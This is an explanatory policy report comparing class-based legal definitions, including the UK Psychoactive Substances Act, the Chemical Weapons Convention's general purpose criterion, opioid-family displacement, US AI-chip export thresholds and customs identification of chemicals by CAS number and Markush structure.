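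Most of the shops closed within months, but the Act led to only a handful of convictions in its first five years. Prosecutors had to prove that a little-studied powder could significantly disturb someone's mind, and forensic scientists often could not supply the evidence. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) predicted that the British version would be no easier to enforce.

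### How the British Act defines its target

Under the UK's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, a substance is psychoactive if it can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Unlike the Irish definition, this one does not require the effect to be significant. Neither definition requires proof of harm.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their psychoactive effect. That definition would cover even tea, so the Act needs exemptions. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food, along with drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. It also exempts the work of health professionals and research that an ethics committee has approved. Ministers can add exemptions after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, if both Houses of Parliament agree.

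The 2016 Act bans first and exempts afterwards so that it can keep up with new drugs. UK Police Law Blog notes that lists of named drugs had fallen behind the market. The Act covers a new compound from the day someone makes it, and anyone who wants to sell it as a drug needs an exemption.

Barrister Blogger points out that the definition is wide enough to include air freshener and flowers. A florist's ordinary sales are still legal, because supply is an offence only if the supplier knows that someone is likely to consume the substance for its psychoactive effects, or is reckless about whether they will. The Act therefore combines a rule about effect with a rule about purpose. For example, a hardware shop can legally sell glue, but selling it to someone for sniffing is an offence.

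That second rule probably explains why the Act has caused researchers so little trouble. A company that screens compounds in plates is not supplying them for anyone to get high on, so the Act does not affect it. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no evidence of damage to exempt activities or trade, and the government had not needed to change the list of exemptions. The cannabinoid definition of 2016 caused researchers far more trouble, although it was worded much more narrowly.

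The duties are also lighter. Possession is legal outside prisons and other places of detention, and the maximum sentence for supply is seven years, compared with life for a Class A drug.

### What happened after the ban

The Act came into force on 26 May 2016 and ended most open selling. Six months later, police forces reported that 31 head shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British websites that it thought were selling them. Only 19 were still active once the ban began, and three remained by August 2017. Some of the trade moved to street dealers, and prices rose. Crew, a Scottish drugs charity, reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoid had risen from £7 to £12 in three years.

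The Home Office's figures on use and harm are more mixed. They refer to "new psychoactive substances", described to the public in the surveys as legal highs. The surveys cover nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, separately.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the past year, ages 16 to 59, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2017/18) |
| Used in the past year, ages 16 to 24, England and Wales | 2.6% (2015/16) | 1.2% (2017/18) |
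| Used nitrous oxide in the past year, ages 16 to 59, England and Wales | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.3% (2017/18) |
| Adults in treatment in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
| Deaths, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths, Scotland | 125 (year to April 2016) | 304 (year to April 2017) |

The fall in use is the best evidence in the Act's favour. It occurred among people who also told the survey about using other illegal drugs, so they had little reason to hide using these ones after selling them became a crime. Use stayed at 0.1% among everyone else, and overall drug use did not fall. The Home Office therefore thought the Act had probably caused the drop by making the drugs harder to find and more expensive.

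The Scottish deaths are the strongest evidence against it. Etizolam, a sedative that dealers sell as fake Valium, was involved in 259 of the 304, usually alongside heroin or another opioid. The 2016 Act's definition covered etizolam throughout that year. Britain then controlled the drug by name in June 2017, but National Records of Scotland counted 548 deaths involving it in 2018. How the law defines a drug may make little difference when people are already buying it from street dealers.

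The Home Office also had trouble separating the effects of the Act from other causes. The ban took effect across the whole country at once, so there was no region without it for comparison. Police and trading standards officers had begun closing shops months earlier, especially in Scotland. Calls from health workers to the national poisons service about these drugs had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the Act, and they fell to 143 in the year after. In December 2016 Britain put the newest synthetic cannabinoids, which were among the most popular drugs covered by the Act, into Class B of the Misuse of Drugs Act. The Home Office could not tell how many users had switched to other drugs, so it could not say whether drug use or harm had fallen overall.

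One of the Act's aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which chemists alter a drug to escape a ban. A Home Office testing programme found eight substances new to Britain in each of 2015/16 and 2016/17. These numbers are small and the samples varied from year to year, but they don't suggest that the practice had ended. An effect rule removes the incentive to alter a molecule only if it is the strictest rule a maker faces. Under the Act, a new molecule still escaped the heavier penalties of the older Act, as well as the laws of other countries. A Welsh testing service did find fewer new psychoactive substances on sale, 73 in the year after the Act compared with 128 in the year before.

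Transform, a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, argued in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) that the review was an admission of failure, citing the street dealing and the continued arrival of new drugs. The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Both views fit the evidence, because the Act was effective at closing shops but much less effective against dealers.

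### Proving what a substance does

Courts cannot test an unknown drug on volunteers, so prosecutors rely on laboratory evidence. A forensic laboratory first matches the seized substance to a reference sample. Government scientists then provide statements about in-vitro tests, which measure how the compound acts on receptors or cells outside the body. An expert explains to the court why that action, such as activating the cannabinoid receptor, can be expected to affect the mind. If nobody has tested the compound, the police have to commission tests before deciding whether to prosecute.

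Defendants have argued that this kind of test cannot show what a synthetic cannabinoid does to a person, but several Crown Court judges rejected the argument. The argument is easier to answer under the British wording, which requires only that the substance be capable of an effect, than it would be under the Irish wording, which requires a significant effect.

England, Wales and Scotland recorded 272 prosecutions under the Psychoactive Substances Act by early 2018, leading to 183 convictions. England and Wales had 215 prosecutions in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act. Part of the gap exists because the Psychoactive Substances Act has no possession offence. Problems of proof may explain some of the rest. Police in England and Wales dropped 42% of the recorded offences either for lack of evidence or because a prosecution was not in the public interest, but the figures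 do not separate the two reasons. In Scotland, where the law requires corroboration, prosecutions did not begin until May 2017, a year after the Act came into force.

It was also unclear whether the definition covered alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", which people inhale for a brief rush and gay men often use to relax muscles during sex. Parliament voted against exempting them in January 2016. In March the ACMD advised that they needed no exemption because they fell outside the definition. Poppers widen blood vessels, and the rush follows from the change in blood flow, so the ACMD considered their effect on the brain indirect. The government agreed, and shops went on selling them.

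The Court of Appeal undermined that reasoning in 2018, when it held in *R v Rochester* that nitrous oxide was psychoactive and that the Act covered indirect as well as direct effects. Poppers are therefore probably psychoactive substances under the Act, even though the government had said they were not and the product had not changed. Neither a seller reading the Act in 2016 nor the experts who advised ministers could have worked this out.

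Nitrous oxide was hard to classify because it has many ordinary uses. Dentists give it for pain, and cooks use small canisters of it to whip cream. Some defendants argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that this depends on the particular product, so the same gas could be exempt in a hospital but illegal at a festival. Canisters that were not made for medical use, and that the defendants meant to supply purely for recreation, were not medicines.

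The ban on supply did little to reduce nitrous oxide use at first. In 2017/18, 8.8% of people aged 16 to 24 had taken it in the past year, second only to cannabis. The Office for National Statistics later reported a fall among this age group, from 8.7% in the year to March 2020 to 4.2% in the year to March 2023. In November 2023 the government nevertheless put nitrous oxide in Class C by name, mainly to make possession an offence. The ACMD had advised against this because the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm. The new control still needed a rule about purpose, because the gas has ordinary uses such as whipping cream. Possessing it is an offence only if the holder intends someone to inhale it for its effects.

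The 2016 Act had also made naming drugs in temporary orders less attractive. In December 2016 the ACMD recommended temporary orders for etizolam and several other drugs. The minister refused because the 2016 Act does not cover a drug under a temporary order, so prisoners could have possessed these drugs legally.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on purpose far more than the British Act does. Under Article II, chemical weapons include toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

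First, the chemical must be toxic, meaning that its action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This requirement excludes few chemicals, since even caffeine can kill in a large enough dose.

The second step is to ask what the holder intends to do with it. Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine
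- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The type and amount of a chemical have to fit its stated purpose. A waterworks that uses two tonnes of chlorine a month can easily justify keeping six tonnes, a three-month supply, in its tanks. A research laboratory would find it much harder to justify six tonnes for its experiments, and chlorine in an artillery shell has no peaceful purpose.

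Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules, but OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon in Douma in 2018. The criterion covers unlisted agents like this because it applies regardless of a chemical's name. It also covers hostile uses that nobody foresaw because, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the convention defines only the permitted purposes and forbids all others. A herbicide, for example, counts as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people.

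### Why inspectors still need the schedules

Inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is intended for by testing a sample. They can test a drum for sarin or compare a factory's output with its declaration, but chlorine for a swimming pool is chemically identical to chlorine for a bomb. Inspections follow the schedules because if states had to declare every toxic chemical, they would have to declare most of their chemical industry.

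Sellers face a similar difficulty, because a purpose rule requires them to judge what their customers will do. By contrast, a company can compare a molecule with the sarin formula before making any of it. Under the British Act, a shopkeeper with an unfamiliar powder would need a laboratory to test it and would also have to guess how the buyer would use it. An AI developer who had to decide before release whether a model would cause harm would be in much the same position. Rules based on effect or purpose miss very little, but they are easiest to apply after someone has used the item or put it into a weapon.

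The convention makes purpose measurable in a few places. For example, its definition of a weapons production facility covers plants that made certain unscheduled chemicals at any time since 1946. The chemical must be usable as a weapon and have no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. An inspector cannot measure intent, but can ask who buys the chemical and how much they need.

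States must also declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, which the convention defines by effect. States wanted to know which chemicals met this definition, so the OPCW's scientific advisers examined 60 candidates, including 14 that states had already declared, and found that 17 did. The result was a list of names, which is far easier for a police force to use than a definition by effect.

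### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

The permission for law enforcement was the most disputed part of the criterion. In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs to put everyone inside to sleep, then stormed the building. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY (2021).

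These drugs act on the central nervous system. The convention does not mention them as a group, though Schedule 2 names one, the incapacitating agent BZ. They count as toxic chemicals because they incapacitate people. It was unclear whether a government could treat spraying them at a crowd or a gunman as law enforcement.

In OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the members declare that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Switzerland raised the issue in 2008, and Australia joined it as a leading advocate in 2014, according to Walker-Nederkoorn's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). The United States later joined them in proposing a formal decision, which the members adopted on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, according to the American government's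 *Condition 10(C) Report*.

The scientific objection to releasing drugs used in anaesthesia as aerosols is that the dose is hard to control. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for each patient and watch their breathing, but an aerosol spreads unevenly and people differ in how they respond, so a dose strong enough to work quickly may kill those who inhale the most. The OPCW's advisers also found that these drugs do not meet the definition of a riot control agent, because they do more than irritate the senses for a short time.

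The decision interprets the convention without amending it, which mattered politically because a single vote against would have blocked an amendment. An open-ended criterion let a majority settle a disputed case after thirteen years of discussion, though ten members objected. Walker-Nederkoorn said the decision created no new obligations. Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that it contradicted the convention.

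Shulgin also complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it banned, when about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This is a weak argument that the decision covers too much, because the decision rules out only one way of using the chemicals for one purpose. It does not affect the uses he mentioned, so hospital use of fentanyl is as legal as before.

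The complaint is stronger when it is about verification. The United States promoted the decision partly because it suspected Russia and Iran of developing these chemicals for offensive purposes, and thought some states were using the law enforcement exemption as cover. States can no longer cite law enforcement to justify an aerosol weapon, but they can still say that a stock of sedatives is for hospitals. Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as more of the drug than hospitals need or devices designed to spray it. The decision notes that munitions and devices designed to cause death or other harm with these aerosols are themselves chemical weapons.

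The members also asked the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject, since the decision is based on the current state of the science. In OPCW (2025), the advisers recommended considering a workshop on these chemicals before the next review conference.

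## What makers did after class controls: opioids and AI chips

Makers can't easily design around a rule based on purpose. But most class listings define their members by structure or by a measured property, which makers can change. After governments controlled whole classes of synthetic opioids, makers moved to new chemical families. After the United States set limits on AI chips for China, Nvidia designed chips that were just under those limits.

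### From fentanyls to nitazenes

The American rule controlling fentanyl analogues as a class took effect in February 2018. China, where suppliers made most of these drugs, promised in December 2018 to control the whole class and did so from 1 May 2019. New analogues then became rare.

Other opioids took their place. UNODC received its first report of isotonitazene, the earliest modern nitazene, in 2019. By February 2026 it had counted 34 nitazenes in at least 37 countries. Brorphine, the first very potent orphine, appeared in Europe at around the same time as isotonitazene. CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from an American forensic research centre, describes brorphine as a replacement for fentanyl analogues and as probably coming from clandestine laboratories in China.

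The case for displacement here rests mostly on timing. Isotonitazene appeared so soon after the Chinese control that its makers had probably started work before it, perhaps when China announced its plans or when the American rule took effect. They may also have been looking for new products regardless of the controls.

Fentanyl itself stayed on the market. Mexican groups took over much of the production for American buyers, using ingredients from China, so part of the trade shifted to ingredients rather than to a new drug. China began controlling two of those ingredients on 20 July 2025.

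### From nitazenes to orphines

The second switch has left better evidence. Britain's class control on nitazenes began on 15 January 2025 and China's on 1 July, according to UNODC's *China* (2025). Detections of orphines then rose, especially of one called cychlorphine. EUDA's *Cychlorphine* (2026) gives figures from the European Union and Norway:

| Cychlorphine in Europe | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
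|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 18 | 142 | 68 |
| Deaths with confirmed exposure | 1 | 16 | 14 |
| Share of used syringes containing it, Latvia (November and December) | 6% | 56% | No figure |

The agency recorded one death in August 2024, no confirmed cases in the next eleven months, and 30 in the eight months after that. All 16 deaths in 2025 came in August or later.

The UN figures cover more of the world. Fourteen countries had reported 11 orphines by February 2026, nine of them for the first time in 2024 or 2025. By May, UNODC (2026) had reports of cychlorphine from ten countries, with 182 seizures and 78 deaths. Those deaths were in the United States and Britain, so they do not overlap with the 31 in the European table. In total, toxicologists found the drug in 109 people who died, most of whom had taken other drugs too. Investigators judged that cychlorphine had caused or contributed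 to 17 of the European deaths and did not report its role in the rest.

### Did the Chinese control cause the switch?

Cychlorphine was on sale in Europe by June 2024, and CFSRE (2026) first detected it in the United States in mid-2024, about a year before the Chinese control, so the control cannot have created the orphines. But it may explain why a minor drug became common. CFSRE found that after July 2025 nitazenes became less common in its tests and orphines became more common, which is consistent with a switch from one to the other.

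There is also some evidence of motive. EUDA says sellers offer cychlorphine under its own name as a "legal" substitute for controlled opioids, so at least some of them think its legal status matters to buyers. ACMD (2026) describes the same motive.

Several other explanations could account for part of the rise:

- **Ordinary turnover.** Nearly a quarter of the new substances that UNODC recorded in 2025/6 were synthetic opioids, so some new opioid would probably have appeared without any change in the law. Turnover explains less well why a whole family declined. Individual drugs come and go within a couple of years, but the nitazenes as a group had been spreading since 2019.
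- **A single supplier.** Estonia and Latvia made 215 of the 228 European seizures. One wholesaler changing its stock, or going out of business, could produce much of that pattern. It would not explain the similar shift in American laboratories, and a wholesaler might have dropped nitazenes because of the Chinese law.
- **Better testing.** EUDA put cychlorphine under intensive monitoring in March 2025 and began sending laboratories reference samples in October. Some of the later detections may therefore reflect closer attention. The Latvian syringes are harder to explain this way, since testers there had already found the drug in 2024.

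EUDA concludes that the Chinese control "may partly" explain the increase. DAN 24/7, a Welsh drug helpline, calls the cause unclear in *Orphines*. Most likely, sellers already offered orphines as a sideline, and the control gave them a reason to switch to them. The British control six months earlier had no comparable visible effect, perhaps because Britain buys these drugs, while China makes most of them.

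Nitazenes and orphines are a small part of the American drug market. The University of North Carolina laboratory behind *Nitazene Changes* mostly finds methamphetamine and fentanyl in the samples it receives from around the country, and calls nitazenes a "minuscule part" of what it tests. A large percentage change in nitazenes or orphines may therefore hardly affect the total supply of opioids.

### What it costs to find a new family

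Drug makers find it harder to switch to a new family than to make a new variant within the same one. Within the nitazenes, they could attach a different group to a known molecule and expect it to work, and UNODC received reports of about five new nitazenes a year. Switches between families on the scale described here have happened only twice since 2018. A class control therefore seems to have delayed makers by several years after 2019, whereas controlling a single named drug might have delayed them by months.

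But makers did not have to invent either family. The chemist Paul Janssen developed the orphines as painkillers but gave priority to his work on fentanyls. A 1967 patent describes how to make cychlorphine. The nitazenes are about as old, and two of them have been under international control since 1961. ACMD notes that anyone can look up the synthesis and strength of many orphines in patents, scientific papers and internet forums. A maker still has to read the literature, get a synthesis working and persuade buyers to try the result, but this is far cheaper than drug discovery.

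Janssen's old research also covered more distantly related opioids that have not yet appeared on the street. Nobody knows how many of them would be practical to sell, so it is unclear how many more times makers could switch to a drug from the literature.

The new family may be more dangerous than the old one. Laboratory and animal studies suggest that cychlorphine is stronger than fentanyl. Test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes do not detect orphines, and routine urine tests for opioids are likely to miss cychlorphine. A change of family can therefore make safety measures designed for the old one ineffective, and laboratories need new reference samples before they can count the deaths.

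In 2022, ACMD proposed its first nitazene definition and advised the British government to consider similar controls if variants of brorphine emerged. By the time it published its two orphine definitions in April 2026, England had recorded more than 15 deaths involving orphines since the spring of 2025. According to the Home Office, 12 of them occurred in the last four months of 2025. Of the seven orphines named in the temporary order that followed, three had been involved in British deaths and the other four were on sale elsewhere in Europe. The order lasts for up to a year and allows sentences of up to 14 years for supply, but it does not make simple possession an offence.

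Other governments were further behind. In the spring of 2026, 16 of the 27 EU countries had no restrictions on cychlorphine, and the World Health Organization had not begun to assess it. A new family may take at least as long to control as a new variant, because the existing class definition doesn't cover it.

### The American limits on AI chips

Drug makers have to find another molecule that works, while a chip designer facing a numerical limit can make a slower version of a chip it already sells.

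In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second.

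Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, had a processing performance score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400. It modified its newer and far faster H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Intel also released a cut-down chip. All this took only a few months, according to *All In*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy.

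Selling the A800 and H800 to Chinese customers was legal. The chips were slower at sharing data across a large group of chips, which matters when training big models, but customers still got nearly all the computing power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable" training capability.

### The formulas of 2023

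BIS announced a new rule on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. It dropped interconnect speed, kept the performance limit and added a measure of how tightly a designer has packed that performance onto the silicon:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

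If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The area includes only the computing parts that use modern transistors, so separate memory chips are left out. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Dividing that by its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04. BIS set the top density limit just below that, at 5.92.

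The density measure let BIS control weaker chips without controlling too many harmless ones. A limit of 4,800 was too high by itself because customers might buy several small chips to do the work of one large one. CSET explains that a limit of 1,600 alone would have covered old data centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates the newer, more efficient designs from the older ones.

For chips meant for data centres, the rule has four tests:

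| Requirement for export to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance application to BIS | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Advance application to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Gaming chips face only the 4,800 limit, and those that reach it face only the lighter requirement. Nvidia's L4 data centre chip and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti gaming card both have a TPP of 1,936. The L4 needs a full licence because its density is about 6.6, but Nvidia could sell the gaming card freely. A company cannot avoid the stricter tests just by calling a product a gaming card, because BIS also considers whether its technical features suit a data centre.

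With this rule, BIS tried to anticipate chip designers' next moves. The lower two tests were meant to cover chips beneath the 2022 limit that the agency called "still useful for training advanced AI", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. Rhodium Group summarized the message to the industry as "don't even bother" designing for China, because the rules would catch up.

BIS had to weigh this against the burden on exporters. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the rule, records a complaint from one company or trade body that the 2022 controls had affected tens of millions of separate products and components, each of which needed checking. Others wanted more time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. Buying early is another way around a class rule, and CSET expected Chinese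 companies to rely partly on chips they had already imported.

### Three chips, each just under a limit

Nvidia responded to the class control on AI chips with three new data centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives their specifications. Samples were due in November 2023, the month the rule took effect.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit it stays under | Margin |
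|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The H20, the most powerful of them, meets none of the four tests. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the first test's threshold of 4,800 and the third's of 2,400. It exceeds the second test's TPP threshold of 1,600, but its density of 2.9 is below the 5.92 that test also requires and the 3.2 required by the fourth. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or even an advance application.

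The H20 belongs to the same family of designs as the H100 and uses a similarly large piece of silicon. Most of its computing power is switched off, which reduces both its TPP and its density. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a customer would need almost seven H20s to match its raw computing power.

The H20 performed very well on other measures. Its interconnect ran at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's speed, because BIS no longer limited interconnect speed. It could also read 4 terabytes from memory each second, more than the standard H100. Memory speed is very important for running a finished AI model because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters to produce each piece of text. BIS had written the rule around training, and Nvidia sold China a chip that was poor at the arithmetic of training but very good at running models.

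### From a formula to a letter

This time BIS left the formula unchanged, and on 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to "any other circuits" that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia (2025) in a filing to investors. So the restriction named one item and used it to define a class. The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

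Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the MI308, a chip made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, also needed a licence. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and orders it had placed with suppliers. Designing a product to fit a limit is profitable only while the limit stays the same, and this one had lasted nearly eighteen months.

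In the summer of 2025 the American government changed direction and agreed to license the H20, which it had earlier stopped by letter. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for the H200 case by case. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more than six times the TPP of the H20. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, with a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

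Few H200s reached mainland China. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August 2026, after Chinese chips had taken much of the market. Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that November, and that Nvidia had stopped shipments with no plans to resume them. The thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but US licensing decisions and Chinese import policy now have more influence on what Chinese companies can buy.

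Chinese companies can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. CSET pointed out this gap in the controls in 2023, and BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to chips in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass the chips on.

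### How good the substitute is

Makers switched to substitutes in both cases, but the substitutes differed in quality. A user who switches from a nitazene to cychlorphine gets an opioid at least as strong as fentanyl, because a definition based on molecular structure doesn't limit the strength of drugs outside it. A performance threshold does limit the performance of chips outside it. Under the 2023 rule, a data centre chip sold to China without a licence had to have a TPP below 2,400 unless its density was extremely low. The A800, which Nvidia designed for the first rule, kept all of the A100's processing performance, while the H20, designed for the 2023 rule, had about 85% less than the H100.

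Designers can still build products that fall just under a numerical limit. BIS added a zone of lighter controls below the main limit, and Nvidia designed chips that fell below that zone too. Setting the numbers lower would have made the best permitted chip weaker, but it would also have controlled more ordinary products. It would not have limited memory speed, which was not part of the rule, or interconnect speed, which no longer was. A regulator choosing a threshold therefore has to consider what the best product just below it could do, including on properties left out of the formula.

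The American government could deal with the H20 by writing to its maker, Nvidia, which has a known address, publishes its chips' specifications and had billions of dollars at stake in staying within the law. The makers of cychlorphine are anonymous and their customers can switch suppliers, so governments have to rely on definitions broad enough to cover the next drug or on finding it quickly once it appears.

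## Deciding whether a given item is in the class

A definition broad enough to cover new opioids or nerve agents helps only if someone recognises the substances it covers. At a border, that person is usually a customs officer with no training in chemistry. These officers have "just seconds" to judge a substance, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*.

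### Matching a name and a number

Nobody can identify a chemical by looking at it, so Sandia National Laboratories' *Chemicals in CIT* (2011), a set of training slides for customs officers, concentrates on names and codes. Names are unreliable. For example, Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, but an exporter can also correctly call it thiodiethanol or 2-hydroxyethyl sulfide.

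A registry number avoids that problem. Since 1965, the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, has given a permanent number to each substance it finds in the scientific literature. Thiodiglycol is 111-48-8. The number carries no chemical information, but its last digit is a check on the rest. To calculate that digit, the other digits are multiplied, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the results are added. The last digit of the sum is the check digit. For thiodiglycol, 8×1 + 4×2 + 1×3 + 1×4 + 1×5 = 28, which gives 8. If a clerk mistypes a digit, the two will usually not match.

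If the CAS registry number on the paperwork is also on the control list, the officer can ask for the permit. But that number is typically on the inner packaging or the safety data sheet, and the codes that are easier to find are less specific than the list. Thiodiglycol's United Nations transport number, 3334, also applies to other chemicals. Customs tariff codes are the same worldwide only to six digits, too few to identify a chemical. An older OPCW handbook, *Chemicals Ordered by Schedule and CAS registry number*, lists two relatives of sarin under one code, 2931.00, which also covered many ordinary industrial compounds. Some countries, including Australia, have added their own digits to identify weapons precursors.

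### One chemical, several numbers

Sarin has three CAS registry numbers, one for the ordinary mixture of its two mirror-image forms and one for each form, but the schedule prints only the mixture's number. Salts cause the same problem. The Australia Group's list of weapons precursors, which names 89 chemicals individually, has separate entries for the free form and a salt of one compound.

Versions of a chemical with different isotopes can also have their own registry numbers. OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) points out that about 5% of ordinary mustard gas consists of molecules with a less common isotope of sulphur. If the printed numbers decided what was on the schedule, a state could stockpile mustard gas made with heavy hydrogen and argue that it was legal. Armies have also filled weapons with a blend of two mustard agents, both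 on Schedule 1, and the blend has its own number, which is not in the schedules. Because of gaps like these, the OPCW's scientific advisers did not want registry numbers alone to decide whether a chemical is covered.

It is even harder to decide whether a chemical is covered when the entry defines a family. *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) discusses a Schedule 2 family of ten precursors, with 84 known variants if salts and isotopic versions are counted. The entry gives no name or number for any of them, so an officer with a customs form would find it "virtually impossible" to tell whether a chemical belonged.

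The Australia Group names its chemicals individually for this reason, but this has left gaps in its list, which includes only one of the ten precursors. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared 25 tonnes of another. Costanzi and colleagues think Syria may have turned to the unlisted chemical because it had trouble buying the listed one.

### Establishing the structure

To apply a class rule, someone first has to know what the molecule is. If the paperwork gives the correct chemical name, a chemist or a computer program can work out the structure from it. An unlabelled powder has to go to a laboratory to be identified.

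Forensic laboratories commonly use a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. The chemist compares the resulting pattern with that of a reference sample of a known substance. For a new drug, there may be no reference sample. The chemist can then try to work out the molecule's structure from its fragments and from nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms are connected but needs more and purer material than the residue in a syringe. Chemists are also working on ways to identify substances without reference samples, and an outside speaker addressed the OPCW's advisers on this subject in 2022 (OPCW, 2022).

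A class rule can make the laboratory's job easier. Suppose a chemist can tell that a small group is attached to a ring but not which of three positions it occupies. If the law names only one of the three versions, the chemist cannot say whether the sample is illegal. If the law covers the group at any position, the sample is illegal whichever version it is. The class rule doesn't help when the chemist is unsure about a feature the rule depends on, such as whether the group is on the ring or on a side chain.

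The laboratory separates a mixture into its components and checks each one. This works for a blend of two mustard agents but not for chlorinated paraffins, which it has to measure as a whole.

### From a written rule to a computer query

Patent lawyers had to describe open-ended families of molecules long before drug legislators did. In 1924 the chemist Eugene Markush applied for an American patent on a whole group of dyes, using a general formula instead of a list. Chemists still call such a formula a Markush structure, and the sarin entry is one written out in words. Mihala, Villei and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to the Challenge Posed by the Generic Control of Substances*, distinguish four kinds of variation:

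- a position can hold any group from a list
- a group can attach at different places
- a piece of a chain or ring can repeat
- a general term, such as "aryl", can stand for a very large or unlimited set of groups

To see how a program uses such a definition, suppose a perfume trade body restricts "any alkyl acetate whose alkyl group contains three to six carbon atoms". The core is the acetate part, which has two carbons and two oxygens, and the variable part is the alkyl group. The table gives three molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. C and O stand for carbon and oxygen atoms, "=" is a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a repeated digit marks where a ring closes. Hydrogen atoms are left out.

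| Molecule | SMILES | Group in the variable position | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoamyl acetate (banana flavouring) | CC(=O)OCCC(C)C | Branched chain of five carbons | Yes |
| Ethyl acetate (nail varnish remover) | CC(=O)OCC | Chain of two carbons | No |
| Cyclohexyl acetate (fruit flavouring) | CC(=O)OC1CCCCC1 | Ring of six carbons | Unclear |

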